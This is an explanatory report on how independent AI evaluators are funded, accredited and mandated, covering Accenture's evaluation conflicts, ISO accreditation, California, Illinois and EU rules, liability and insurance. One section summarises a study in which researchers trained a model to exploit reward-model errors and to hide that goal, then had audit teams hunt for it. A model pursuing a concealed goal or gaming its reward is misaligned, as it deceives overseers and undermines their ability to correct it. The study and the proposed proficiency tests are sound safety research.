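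Accenture also sells the work of Anthropic's rivals. It announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before announcing a similar one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). In October 2026 it began offering to place engineers in US federal agencies to build AI agents on Google's Gemini models (Morningstar, *Accenture, Google Team Up on Agentic AI Capabilities for Federal Agencies*, 2026). Anthropic also competes with Accenture. In May it launched a company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investor to help mid-sized businesses use AI, which Fortune (2026) described as direct competition for the largest consulting firms.

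Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI will improve Accenture's evaluations. It also says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Outside evaluators, it says, make Anthropic's own responsibility for safety "more verifiable" without reducing it. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, made the commercial case for the wider partnership in December 2025, saying the two companies' combined skills would let organisations "embed AI everywhere responsibly and at speed". Customers may buy more AI services from a firm that knows how to test the models.

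The money could also relieve the shortage of evaluators. The companies together expect to invest at least $400 million a year on average, while METR raised about $71 million in six months. Neither METR nor SecureBio could expand that quickly.

Accenture's size gives it some protection from Anthropic. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Anthropic also needs Accenture's sales force and could not easily cut it off. In the formula, *B* is large but *d* may be fairly small.

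A bad report on Claude could hurt Accenture even if Anthropic did not retaliate. Accenture tells its customers that Claude is ready for use in hospitals and banks, and some might cancel projects if Accenture's own evaluators found otherwise. But customers worried only about Claude could switch to OpenAI's or Google's models, which Accenture also sells. Accenture therefore has less reason to hide a fault that only Claude has than one that all the leading models share, and shared faults could be more dangerous.

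Financial auditors are not allowed to have this kind of relationship with a client. Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while earning consulting fees for installing PeopleSoft's products and developing a product with it. In 2004 a judge at the SEC barred the firm from taking on new publicly listed audit clients for six months, although nobody alleged that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong. Accenture itself began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and separated from it the year before Enron collapsed.

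AI evaluators have no binding rule of this kind. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, would exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. On any ordinary reading, that excludes Accenture. Anthropic's criteria are looser. It wrote in October that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture, which has $70 billion in revenue, can sell a great deal of Claude and still meet these criteria.

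Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators out of sales, not tying their pay to the Anthropic business, and publishing how much the two companies pay each other. These steps wouldn't change the interests of Accenture's shareholders. Anthropic would do better to give Accenture work that another team can rerun, such as attacks on safeguards, where Accenture's large staff is most useful. Evaluators who don't sell Claude should judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

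## Whether accreditation can tell good assessors from bad ones

An honest assessor can still be bad at the job. A hospital or insurer that relies on an AI assessment usually can't judge its quality, and some developers would be happy with an assessor who misses things. Many industries deal with this through accreditation, in which a higher body examines the assessors and publishes a list of those it considers competent.

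### Who checks the assessor

Experts from manufacturers, laboratories and governments agree on a standard for electric kettles, which might limit how hot the handle can get. A laboratory boils the kettle and measures the handle. An accreditation body has already visited the laboratory, checked its thermometers and watched its staff work, and it comes back regularly. Accreditation bodies also examine one another, and those that pass accept each other's decisions, so a manufacturer doesn't have to pay for the same test in every country.

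*ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, from the American accreditation body IAS, lists this wider acceptance among the benefits IAS offers laboratories. In the EU, mutual recognition has legal force. When France's accreditation body approved CLR Labs, a biometrics laboratory, the approval counted throughout the Union, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*.

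The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish separate requirements for different kinds of assessor.

| Standard | Who it is for | What the accreditation body looks for | Nearest work in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Methods that demonstrably work, calibrated equipment, estimates of error, regular comparison with other laboratories | Measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers |
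| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspectors with sound, consistent professional judgement and a declared degree of independence | Examining a robot or a developer's safeguards on site |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Adequate test evidence, a decision by someone who didn't do the evaluation, later checks on the product where the scheme requires them | Certifying that a model meets a safety standard |
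| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Auditors who understand AI, the relevant law and the client's business; no consulting for the same client | Checking how a company manages its AI |

Only ISO/IEC 42006 deals specifically with AI. ISO/IEC (2025) published it that July for firms that certify companies against 42001, the AI management standard. The final draft bars these firms from advising their certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from doing those clients' internal audits, even under another name. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, has given its first accreditation for certifying AI management systems to BSI, the national standards body.

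### Accredited for what?

A firm accredited under 42006 has shown that it can audit a management system, which is a company's set of policies and procedures. Suppose a developer's policy requires a committee to review the results of a biological test before every release. The auditor confirms from minutes and interviews that the committee met before all five of the year's releases, and the company gets its certificate. But the test might be fifty easy questions from a textbook. A good auditor might ask why the company chose them, but doesn't have to write harder ones, remove the model's safeguards or find a virologist to interpret the answers.

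Accreditation under 17025 comes closer, because a laboratory has to show that its methods work. But it covers only the tests that the accreditation body has examined. In June 2026 a Polish facility with "AI" in its name was accredited to test the security of internet-connected consumer products, according to NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026). A customer who saw only the name and the certificate might think the facility had proved it could test AI models.

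Accreditation also doesn't guarantee independence. The 2012 edition of 17020 allows in-house inspectors as well as fully independent ones. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) describes the 17020 accreditation of a laboratory owned by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The laboratory inspects robots and other machines that companies develop with Halos, NVIDIA's own safety system. It may be very good at this, but anyone relying on its reports should know that NVIDIA owns it.

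### How American laboratories came to compete

Accreditation has probably worked best for ordinary products. In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago to examine the fire risks of electric lighting at the World's Fair. The next year he opened a laboratory there with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which products caused fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

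UL dominated American safety testing for most of the following century. In the early 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, barred employers from using certain equipment unless a nationally recognised laboratory had approved it. The rules named two examples, UL and Factory Mutual, which also grew out of insurance. A smaller rival, MET Laboratories, sued OSHA. In 1988 OSHA opened recognition to any laboratory that could show it was competent and independent, and MET qualified the next year. About twenty organisations are now recognised.

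OSHA recognises a laboratory only for particular test standards and sites. The laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests, and it must inspect their factories to make sure that the products they sell match the ones it tested. It must renew its recognition every five years, and OSHA audits it in the meantime.

Manufacturers choose and pay these laboratories, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their pollution auditors. But the American tests are public and repeatable, so a rival can buy the same toaster and test it again. A laboratory that approves a dangerous product also risks lawsuits and damage to the reputation of the mark that manufacturers pay to use. It is hard to say how many fires the system has prevented, because wiring and appliances have also improved for other reasons. OSHA has sometimes taken years to decide on an application, but it replaced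 a near-monopoly with competition, and there is no obvious sign that testing got worse.

OSHA issued its rule 94 years after Merrill opened his laboratory, and by then it could refer to hundreds of published test standards. An AI regulator that copied the rule today would have very few standards to list.

### The wrong silicone, with a valid certificate

From 2001 until 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with European certification while filling most of them with a cheaper silicone that nobody had approved for medical use. About 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants.

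TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, issued PIP's certificate. It was a notified body, the EU's term for a private certifier that a member state has designated to assess regulated products. Its job was to audit PIP's quality system and examine the implants' design documents. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or look at purchasing records, which could have shown that PIP wasn't buying enough approved silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

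In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether the company was liable. As with the 737 MAX, a product could complete the official process and still be dangerous.

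A North American company in the TÜV Rheinland group is also one of OSHA's recognised laboratories. The two cases therefore probably differ more because of the work the rules required than because of the quality of the firms. OSHA's laboratories have to test the product, whereas PIP's certifier could rely mainly on documents. A certificate for an AI management system also relies on documents, so it would be poor protection against a developer that evaluated one version of a model and sold another.

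### A shortage of certifiers

After PIP, the EU tightened its control of notified bodies. From 2013 the European Commission called for unannounced visits to manufacturers, and experts from several countries began to examine notified bodies together. A stricter regulation took effect in May 2021. It required unannounced visits at least once every five years and made every notified body apply for designation again.

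The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. Only about 20 had qualified under a new regulation by the day it took effect. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Some manufacturers said they would stop selling older devices, and the EU feared that hospitals would run short. In 2023 it extended the deadline for many of these devices to the end of 2027 or 2028.

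The reform was meant to remove weak certifiers, and it presumably removed some. But the EU raised the requirements for certifiers and gave them much more work at the same time. Frontier AI has only a handful of capable assessors, and losing three-quarters of them would leave too few. Governments could avoid this by giving existing assessors provisional status while they qualify, and by making assessments compulsory only once enough have qualified.

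Under the EU's AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, may assess their own systems. Certification by a notified body, an outside certifier designated by a member state's authorities, is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed outside certification, such as medical devices. Many of the bodies that would check AI in medical devices are still certifying older devices under the device rules that began to apply in 2021. Member states were slow to appoint the authorities that designate certifiers, and the committees writing the technical standards missed their deadlines. These delays contributed to the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules. Notified bodies don't certify frontier models themselves, which are supervised by the European AI Office.

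### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), a mark of expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register that many auditors will have to join. The table draws on the enacted texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

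| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor gets | Designation as an IVO | A registration number |
| Who needs it | Nobody | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" |
| Main date | State must have its criteria and procedures ready by January 1, 2028 | Registration is compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
| How the state checks competence | It judges applications against criteria it has yet to write | It doesn't; auditors list any accreditations they hold |
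| Who must hire an auditor | Nobody | Nobody |

To become an IVO, an auditor will have to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, measures and methods it plans to use. The state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also consider whether the applicant is independent of the companies it assesses, including in its operations and management.

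An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO could still favour the company in the hope of being hired again.

The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. SB 813 gives six grounds for it to consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
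- material misrepresentation in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

These are sensible grounds, and few AI assessors have faced a formal penalty for bad work. But the law doesn't require anyone to recheck an IVO's assessments. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency would learn little from these reports about whether a particular audit missed something.

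AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. That would probably include an audit of whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework required by SB 53, but not a study of what a model knows about viruses, such as SecureBio's. Much of today's evaluation work could therefore continue without registration.

The law has fairly strict rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor can't audit its own work, or take a client if another business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. People working on an audit can't discuss a job with the client, which closes one of the loopholes that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, the assessors' own standard. Anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months can't work on the audit. The auditor's report has to describe any material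 gaps in the evidence or access, but it goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Licensed accountants are treated as meeting AB 1405's rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own professional standards. These standards cover competence in general terms, but an accountancy licence is no evidence that its holder can test a model. The state will also rely on complaints to enforce AB 1405. It may investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation, and it can remove the auditor once the auditor has had a chance to respond. In Gujarat, the improvement came with routine rechecks that didn't depend on complaints.

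### Is it too early for state rules?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, wrote a letter opposing California's SB 813, arguing that the state should first decide which uses of AI need an outside audit and what the audit should examine. The Alliance also pointed out that the bill doesn't require an IVO to have any minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. A weak assessor could therefore gain credibility from the state's approval. The Alliance would rather build on international standards and have companies assess the effects of high-risk AI themselves.

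The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but it is right about competence. SB 813 gives the agency a list of factors to consider and lets it decide how demanding to be. An earlier version would have created a commission to write standards for AI systems, but legislators removed the commission on August 24. California may therefore designate expert assessors before it has decided what standards they should assess against. Miranda Bogen of CDT supports the laws as a first step, but told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when expectations are defined.

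The objection that the rules are premature is less convincing. California will never regulate auditors or require audits if it can't regulate auditors until it requires audits, and can't require audits until it has trustworthy auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes several business groups as calling the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", partly because it lacks standards and rules of professional conduct. The committee took this as a reason to create such rules. The Alliance itself had complained about the same gaps a year earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

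Illinois adopted compulsory annual audits for major frontier developers in July (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026), so somebody will have to decide who is fit to carry them out. OpenAI, which belongs to the Alliance, backed both California laws. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that it would prefer federal requirements, but that California could help set "the rules of the road" until Congress acts.

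The Alliance may still be right to worry about conflicting state rules. MLex (2026) reports that Virginia and Connecticut have already set up working groups and pilot programmes on AI auditing. An evaluator with forty staff can't easily qualify separately in ten states. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent audits "to the extent practicable", which would help if other states did the same. But international standards can't yet replace state criteria for frontier models, because they cover managing AI much more thoroughly than testing models for dangerous abilities.

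### Britain starts with people

The UK government judged the market too immature to accredit firms, so in its 2025 assurance roadmap it chose to start with the people who work in them. It planned to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, then a skills framework that could support professional certification. It also promised £11 million for research into new ways of assuring AI.

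The skills framework may be hard to write. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should issue certificates. Some thought technical standards would make the work more consistent, while others thought standards would restrict what assessors looked at.

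Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, but warn that certifying or accrediting professionals is "not a silver bullet". An exam can show that someone understands how to test a model, and an accreditation visit can show that a firm has good procedures, but neither shows how often the firm finds what is wrong with a model.

### A model with a known flaw

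Proficiency testing directly measures how accurate a testing laboratory is. An organiser sends every laboratory a sample of the same water, containing 10 micrograms of lead per litre. The organiser subtracts this true value from each laboratory's answer and divides the difference by an acceptable spread, say 0.5. A laboratory that reports 10.4 scores 0.8, which is fine. One that reports 11.6 scores 3.2, which is a failure, as is any score above 3 or below -3. Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 have to take part in such comparisons where they are available and appropriate.

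An AI equivalent needs a model with a flaw that the organiser knows about and the assessors don't. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a model using a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things it hadn't practised. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this goal.

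Four teams had three days to investigate a model with a hidden goal, knowing nothing about the goal or the model's training. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing the goal, and used tools that identify concepts in its internal workings.

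This result would be hard to interpret as a proficiency test, since the fourth team may have been as skilled as the others and lost because it had less access. To compare assessors fairly, an organiser would have to give them all the same access and time. The certificate would have to state both, because a firm that passed with the model's weights and training data wouldn't have shown that it could find the same flaw through prompts alone.

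One model is also too few to tell a good assessor from a weak one. Suppose a good assessor finds 80% of hidden flaws of a certain difficulty, a weak one finds 30%, and each model is a separate trial.

| Flawed models in the test | Flaws needed to pass | Chance a good assessor passes | Chance a weak assessor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 6 | 97% | 5% |

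With one flawed model, the organiser would pass nearly a third of the weak assessors and fail a fifth of the good ones. Ten would separate the two groups quite well. The test should also include some models without a planted flaw, because otherwise an assessor could pass by reporting something suspicious every time. If it includes five of these and allows one false alarm, an assessor that wrongly reports flaws in half of all sound models would have a 19% chance of passing this part.

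A team of four that spent three days on each of the 15 models would need 180 person-days. At the salaries assumed for the twelve-specialist firm, that comes to nearly $300,000. That firm could afford this every few years, but a new firm might need a grant. The organiser would also need new models regularly, because assessors talk to one another and could learn about the hidden flaws in the old ones.

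### What a pass would be worth

Such a test could support a certificate that makes a narrow claim, for example that in March 2027 this team found eight of ten planted goals in models of a certain size, with full access and three days per model. A customer would learn more from that than from a list of the firm's procedures. The test would also address the Alliance's complaint about SB 813, since the agency could make passing one of its criteria for designation. The certificate should expire after a year or two, because hidden goals may be harder to find in newer models.

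Finding a planted flaw wouldn't show that the assessor could find every kind of flaw. People who plant a flaw choose one they know how to create, and a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may look quite different. The teams in the 2025 experiment also had good reason to expect a flaw, which would encourage them to keep looking. Biological risk would need a separate test with its own experts. For safety, the organiser could plant a harmless stand-in, such as detailed knowledge of an invented chemical process, and see whether assessors could get the model to reveal it.

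Passing a proficiency test also wouldn't show that an assessor is independent. An assessor doesn't risk losing a client by reporting a flaw in the test, so it could do very well and still give a paying developer an easy report. It could also assign its best people to the test and its newest to clients. American rules require medical laboratories to treat proficiency samples like patients' samples for much the same reason. The organiser of a proficiency test for AI assessors could go further and, with a developer's help, include a flawed model in the assessor's normal work without telling the people testing it.

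## What would make companies buy independent evaluations

A proficiency test could show which assessors are good, but it wouldn't make anyone hire them. Most outside evaluation of frontier models is still voluntary. When OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors in November 2026, Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody was forcing the company to do anything.

An assessor needs steady demand before it can hire staff and buy equipment. That demand could come from laws, lawsuits, insurers, customers or public ratings. The source matters because a company that needs a certificate to satisfy a rule will want the quickest and cheapest one the rule accepts, while someone who will lose money if the certificate is wrong will want an accurate one.

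### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor. The requirement is part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must have an audit every year, starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

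Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the conditions for an audit. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so it presumably couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor. Payment also can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read it on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets only a redacted copy.

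The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which mainly requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework that it writes itself. If a company promises in its framework to monitor its internal AI agents, the auditor can find out whether the monitors were running and who read the alerts. This check is useful, but the auditor doesn't have to test a model or say whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible.

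In Illinois, a company that fails to have the required audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit, their second level, at $1 million or more, so the first fine could cost less than the audit. Companies would probably still have the audit, because otherwise they would have to explain themselves to the public and to other governments. But fines of this size give them little reason to buy a better audit than the law requires.

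OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly meet the thresholds, and Amazon, Microsoft and a few Chinese developers may. That suggests five to ten audits a year. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, these audits would bring in $1.5 million to $6 million at AAL-1, or about $5 million to $10 million at the lowest AAL-2 price. One firm of twelve specialists could do them all and still need other work.

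The act may matter more as a model for other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three. OpenAI has endorsed the framework the three laws share and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But the shared framework doesn't include the compulsory audit, which only Illinois has.

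### Europe's external evaluators

The evaluations in the EU's code of practice are closer to what METR and SecureBio do. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each of their most capable models for each major risk. The four major risks in the code are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A qualified evaluator has expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security.

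The code has two exceptions. One covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the full process. This makes sense for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself and has an interest in finding the new model similar to the old one.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator, despite searching early and, for example, keeping a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is fair to a company that has tried to find one. But when there are fewer qualified evaluators, companies can use the exception more often, which leaves less work to attract new evaluators.

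The code's drafters estimated in 2025 that its safety chapter concerned between 5 and 15 companies worldwide. If ten companies each released two models a year that needed fresh tests for all four risks, they would need 80 evaluations a year, or 40 if exceptions covered half of them. Even 40 is far more than Illinois will produce, although each job is smaller and one assessor might handle several risks under a single contract.

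These numbers depend on how strict the European AI Office is. The code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that stays out still has to satisfy the office by other means. The office can fine developers and decide how hard they must look for an evaluator before claiming that none was available. If it accepts weak excuses, most of this demand will disappear.

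### Mandates still on paper

Congress has passed no equivalent. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that OpenAI was backing the proposed FRONTIER Act in September 2026, but the bill didn't become law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. In July, Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, had suggested that such a body could resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join that authority. If AI companies weren't also required to join their industry's body, it would provide work for evaluators only while its members chose to pay for it.

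California has gone further in the past month. In September Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the theory of regulatory markets, to advise the state's Government Operations Agency on updating AI safety laws. The agency released its report on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and that companies be required to undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, adds that officials could shut down a dangerous system if its developer refused to act.

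Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026), or AB 1, introduced on December 7, turns the recommendation on oversight into a specific plan. The state would assign embedded evaluators to every frontier developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Illinois. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that AB 1 and another bill introduced the same day carry out the report's recommendations and in some places go further.

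A developer such as Safe Superintelligence could avoid the Illinois audit indefinitely by earning less than $500 million. AB 1 counts spending instead of revenue, so it might still cover the company if it has trained a large enough model.

AB 1 would create much more work than the Illinois act. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people and covered one main subject. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments be continuous and cover at least three areas: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. At two and a half people for each area, ten developers would need 75 evaluators, more than twice METR's staff. At the salaries and benefits assumed for the twelve-specialist firm, those evaluators would cost about $28 million a year, before any security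 or computing costs.

| Mandate | Status in December 2026 | Companies covered | Work created in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Law; audits start in 2028 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 compliance audits |
| EU code of practice | In effect; voluntary, but linked to a binding law | 5 to 15 | 40 to 80 evaluations, each of one model for one risk |
| California's AB 1 | Introduced December 7 | About 10 | About 75 full-time evaluators |

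Apart from the EU's range of 5 to 15 companies, the figures in the last two columns are rough estimates. The third row also depends on AB 1, which may not pass. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, but the bill still has to get through the legislature, and the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation, but it comes with no bill to fill that gap.

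### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

The 2025 version of SB 813, California's law on independent verification organisations, would have let developers use certification by a state-approved private body as a legal defence if their AI system later injured someone or damaged property. The version that Newsom signed in September 2026 gives developers much less protection. An audit is relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive, so a jury can hear about a favourable report and still find that the developer was careless.

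Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident for which a court would award $500 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. A lenient audit costs $300,000 and finds nothing. A rigorous one costs $1 million and finds faults that cost $3 million to repair, but the repairs halve the chance of an accident. If an accident happens and the court considers the audit, the lenient report reduces the developer's chance of losing by 10% and the rigorous report by 30%.

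| How the court treats the audit | Net gain from a lenient audit ($m) | Net gain from a rigorous audit ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| As a complete defence | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| As relevant but not conclusive | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| It ignores the audit | -0.3 | 1.0 |

If any audit were a complete defence, the developer would buy the lenient one, since the court would never ask how good it was. Under the final rule, the rigorous audit is worth more. Most of its value comes from preventing accidents, and some from persuading juries. But if the repairs cost more than $4.8 million, the lenient audit would again be the better buy.

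The final rule also makes an audit less attractive overall, so a developer that expects few lawsuits may skip it. Supporters of the original bargain could reasonably say that a voluntary scheme needs a large reward, but theirs would have drawn companies to the easiest certifier the state allowed, and the state would have had to catch every lenient one.

Jurors will also need standards to judge a developer against. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the state commission that legislators removed from the bill would have written minimum standards based on existing law and advanced standards based on the best emerging practice. A jury could then have learned whether a developer had done what the law required or much more. Without those standards, lawyers will probably argue about whether the auditor asked the right questions.

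A good audit can also hurt the company that buys it. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, because they can reveal problems a company knew about and didn't fix. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A cautious company might therefore avoid a voluntary audit, or have its lawyers commission one that nobody else will see. Illinois requires an audit but lets the company choose its auditor.

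Companies whose chatbots talk to children already face serious liability risk. Parents have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the suicides of teenagers. In September California passed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or the child's parent, can sue. An operator that buys a sloppy audit may therefore have to defend it against a family's lawyers. That threat probably encourages accurate audits more than a fine would. The audit requirement will also give work to child-safety specialists, whom the frontier laws largely ignore.

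The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive to prevent catastrophes. Nobody has yet sued a developer over a biological attack, and a victim would struggle to prove that a model made the difference. A company also can't pay out more than it owns. If an accident would do $1 trillion of damage and the company is worth $100 billion, the risk of being sued gives it reason to worry about only a tenth of the harm.

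### The insurers who inspected boilers

Insurers have sometimes created good assessors because they needed them. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. The next year, businessmen and engineers in Hartford, Connecticut, started a company to inspect and insure steam boilers. They borrowed the idea from Manchester, where mill owners and engineers had set up an inspection association in the 1850s and a rival company had then offered insurance as well.

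The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent an inspector to look for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves. If the owner wouldn't make repairs, the company could refuse cover. It generally spent more of its premiums on inspections than on claims, which made commercial sense because an inspection cost far less than an explosion. Many American states still accept an insurer's boiler inspection in place of a government one.

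The owner paid for all this, as in any system where the assessed party pays, but the inspector's employer had to pay for the damage if there was an explosion. An easy pass might please a customer, but the company could be paying for a destroyed factory a month later. In the earlier formula for an assessor's honesty, this means the loss from a false pass didn't depend on a regulator or a journalist discovering it.

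Boilers were also unusually well suited to insurance because explosions were frequent enough to learn from. North America had at least 10,000 between 1870 and 1910, so an insurer with thousands of policies could learn which designs failed, charge their owners more, and check whether its inspectors had missed anything.

### What insurers will cover today

A few companies are trying to do the same for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents, an audit against it and insurance for agents that pass. Its founders include a former chief operating officer of METR. The standard, AIUC-1, covers risks such as leaked data, harmful answers and agents taking actions they shouldn't, and it requires repeated technical tests for certified companies. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, announced insurance for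 its voice agents after they were tested with more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

Armilla, a Canadian company, sells a policy at the Lloyd's of London insurance market that pays when a business's AI performs much worse than it did when the policy began. If a customer-service chatbot went from answering correctly 95% of the time to 85%, the insurer might have to pay. The insurer therefore has to measure the starting figure properly. If it accepts an exaggerated 95%, it will soon be paying claims even if the chatbot hasn't got worse.

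These insurers want accurate evaluations, but mostly of products that businesses build on top of frontier models. They also have less reason to be strict if they earn a commission while other insurers pay the claims.

Many of the large insurers have instead been moving to exclude AI risks from some policies, and an insurer has no reason to pay for evaluations of a risk it doesn't cover. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

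Exclusions could still create some demand indirectly. A business that loses its cover may look for a specialist insurer, and that insurer will want an assessment. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were considering using investors' money to settle large claims because insurers wouldn't offer them enough cover.

### Why the largest losses are hard to price

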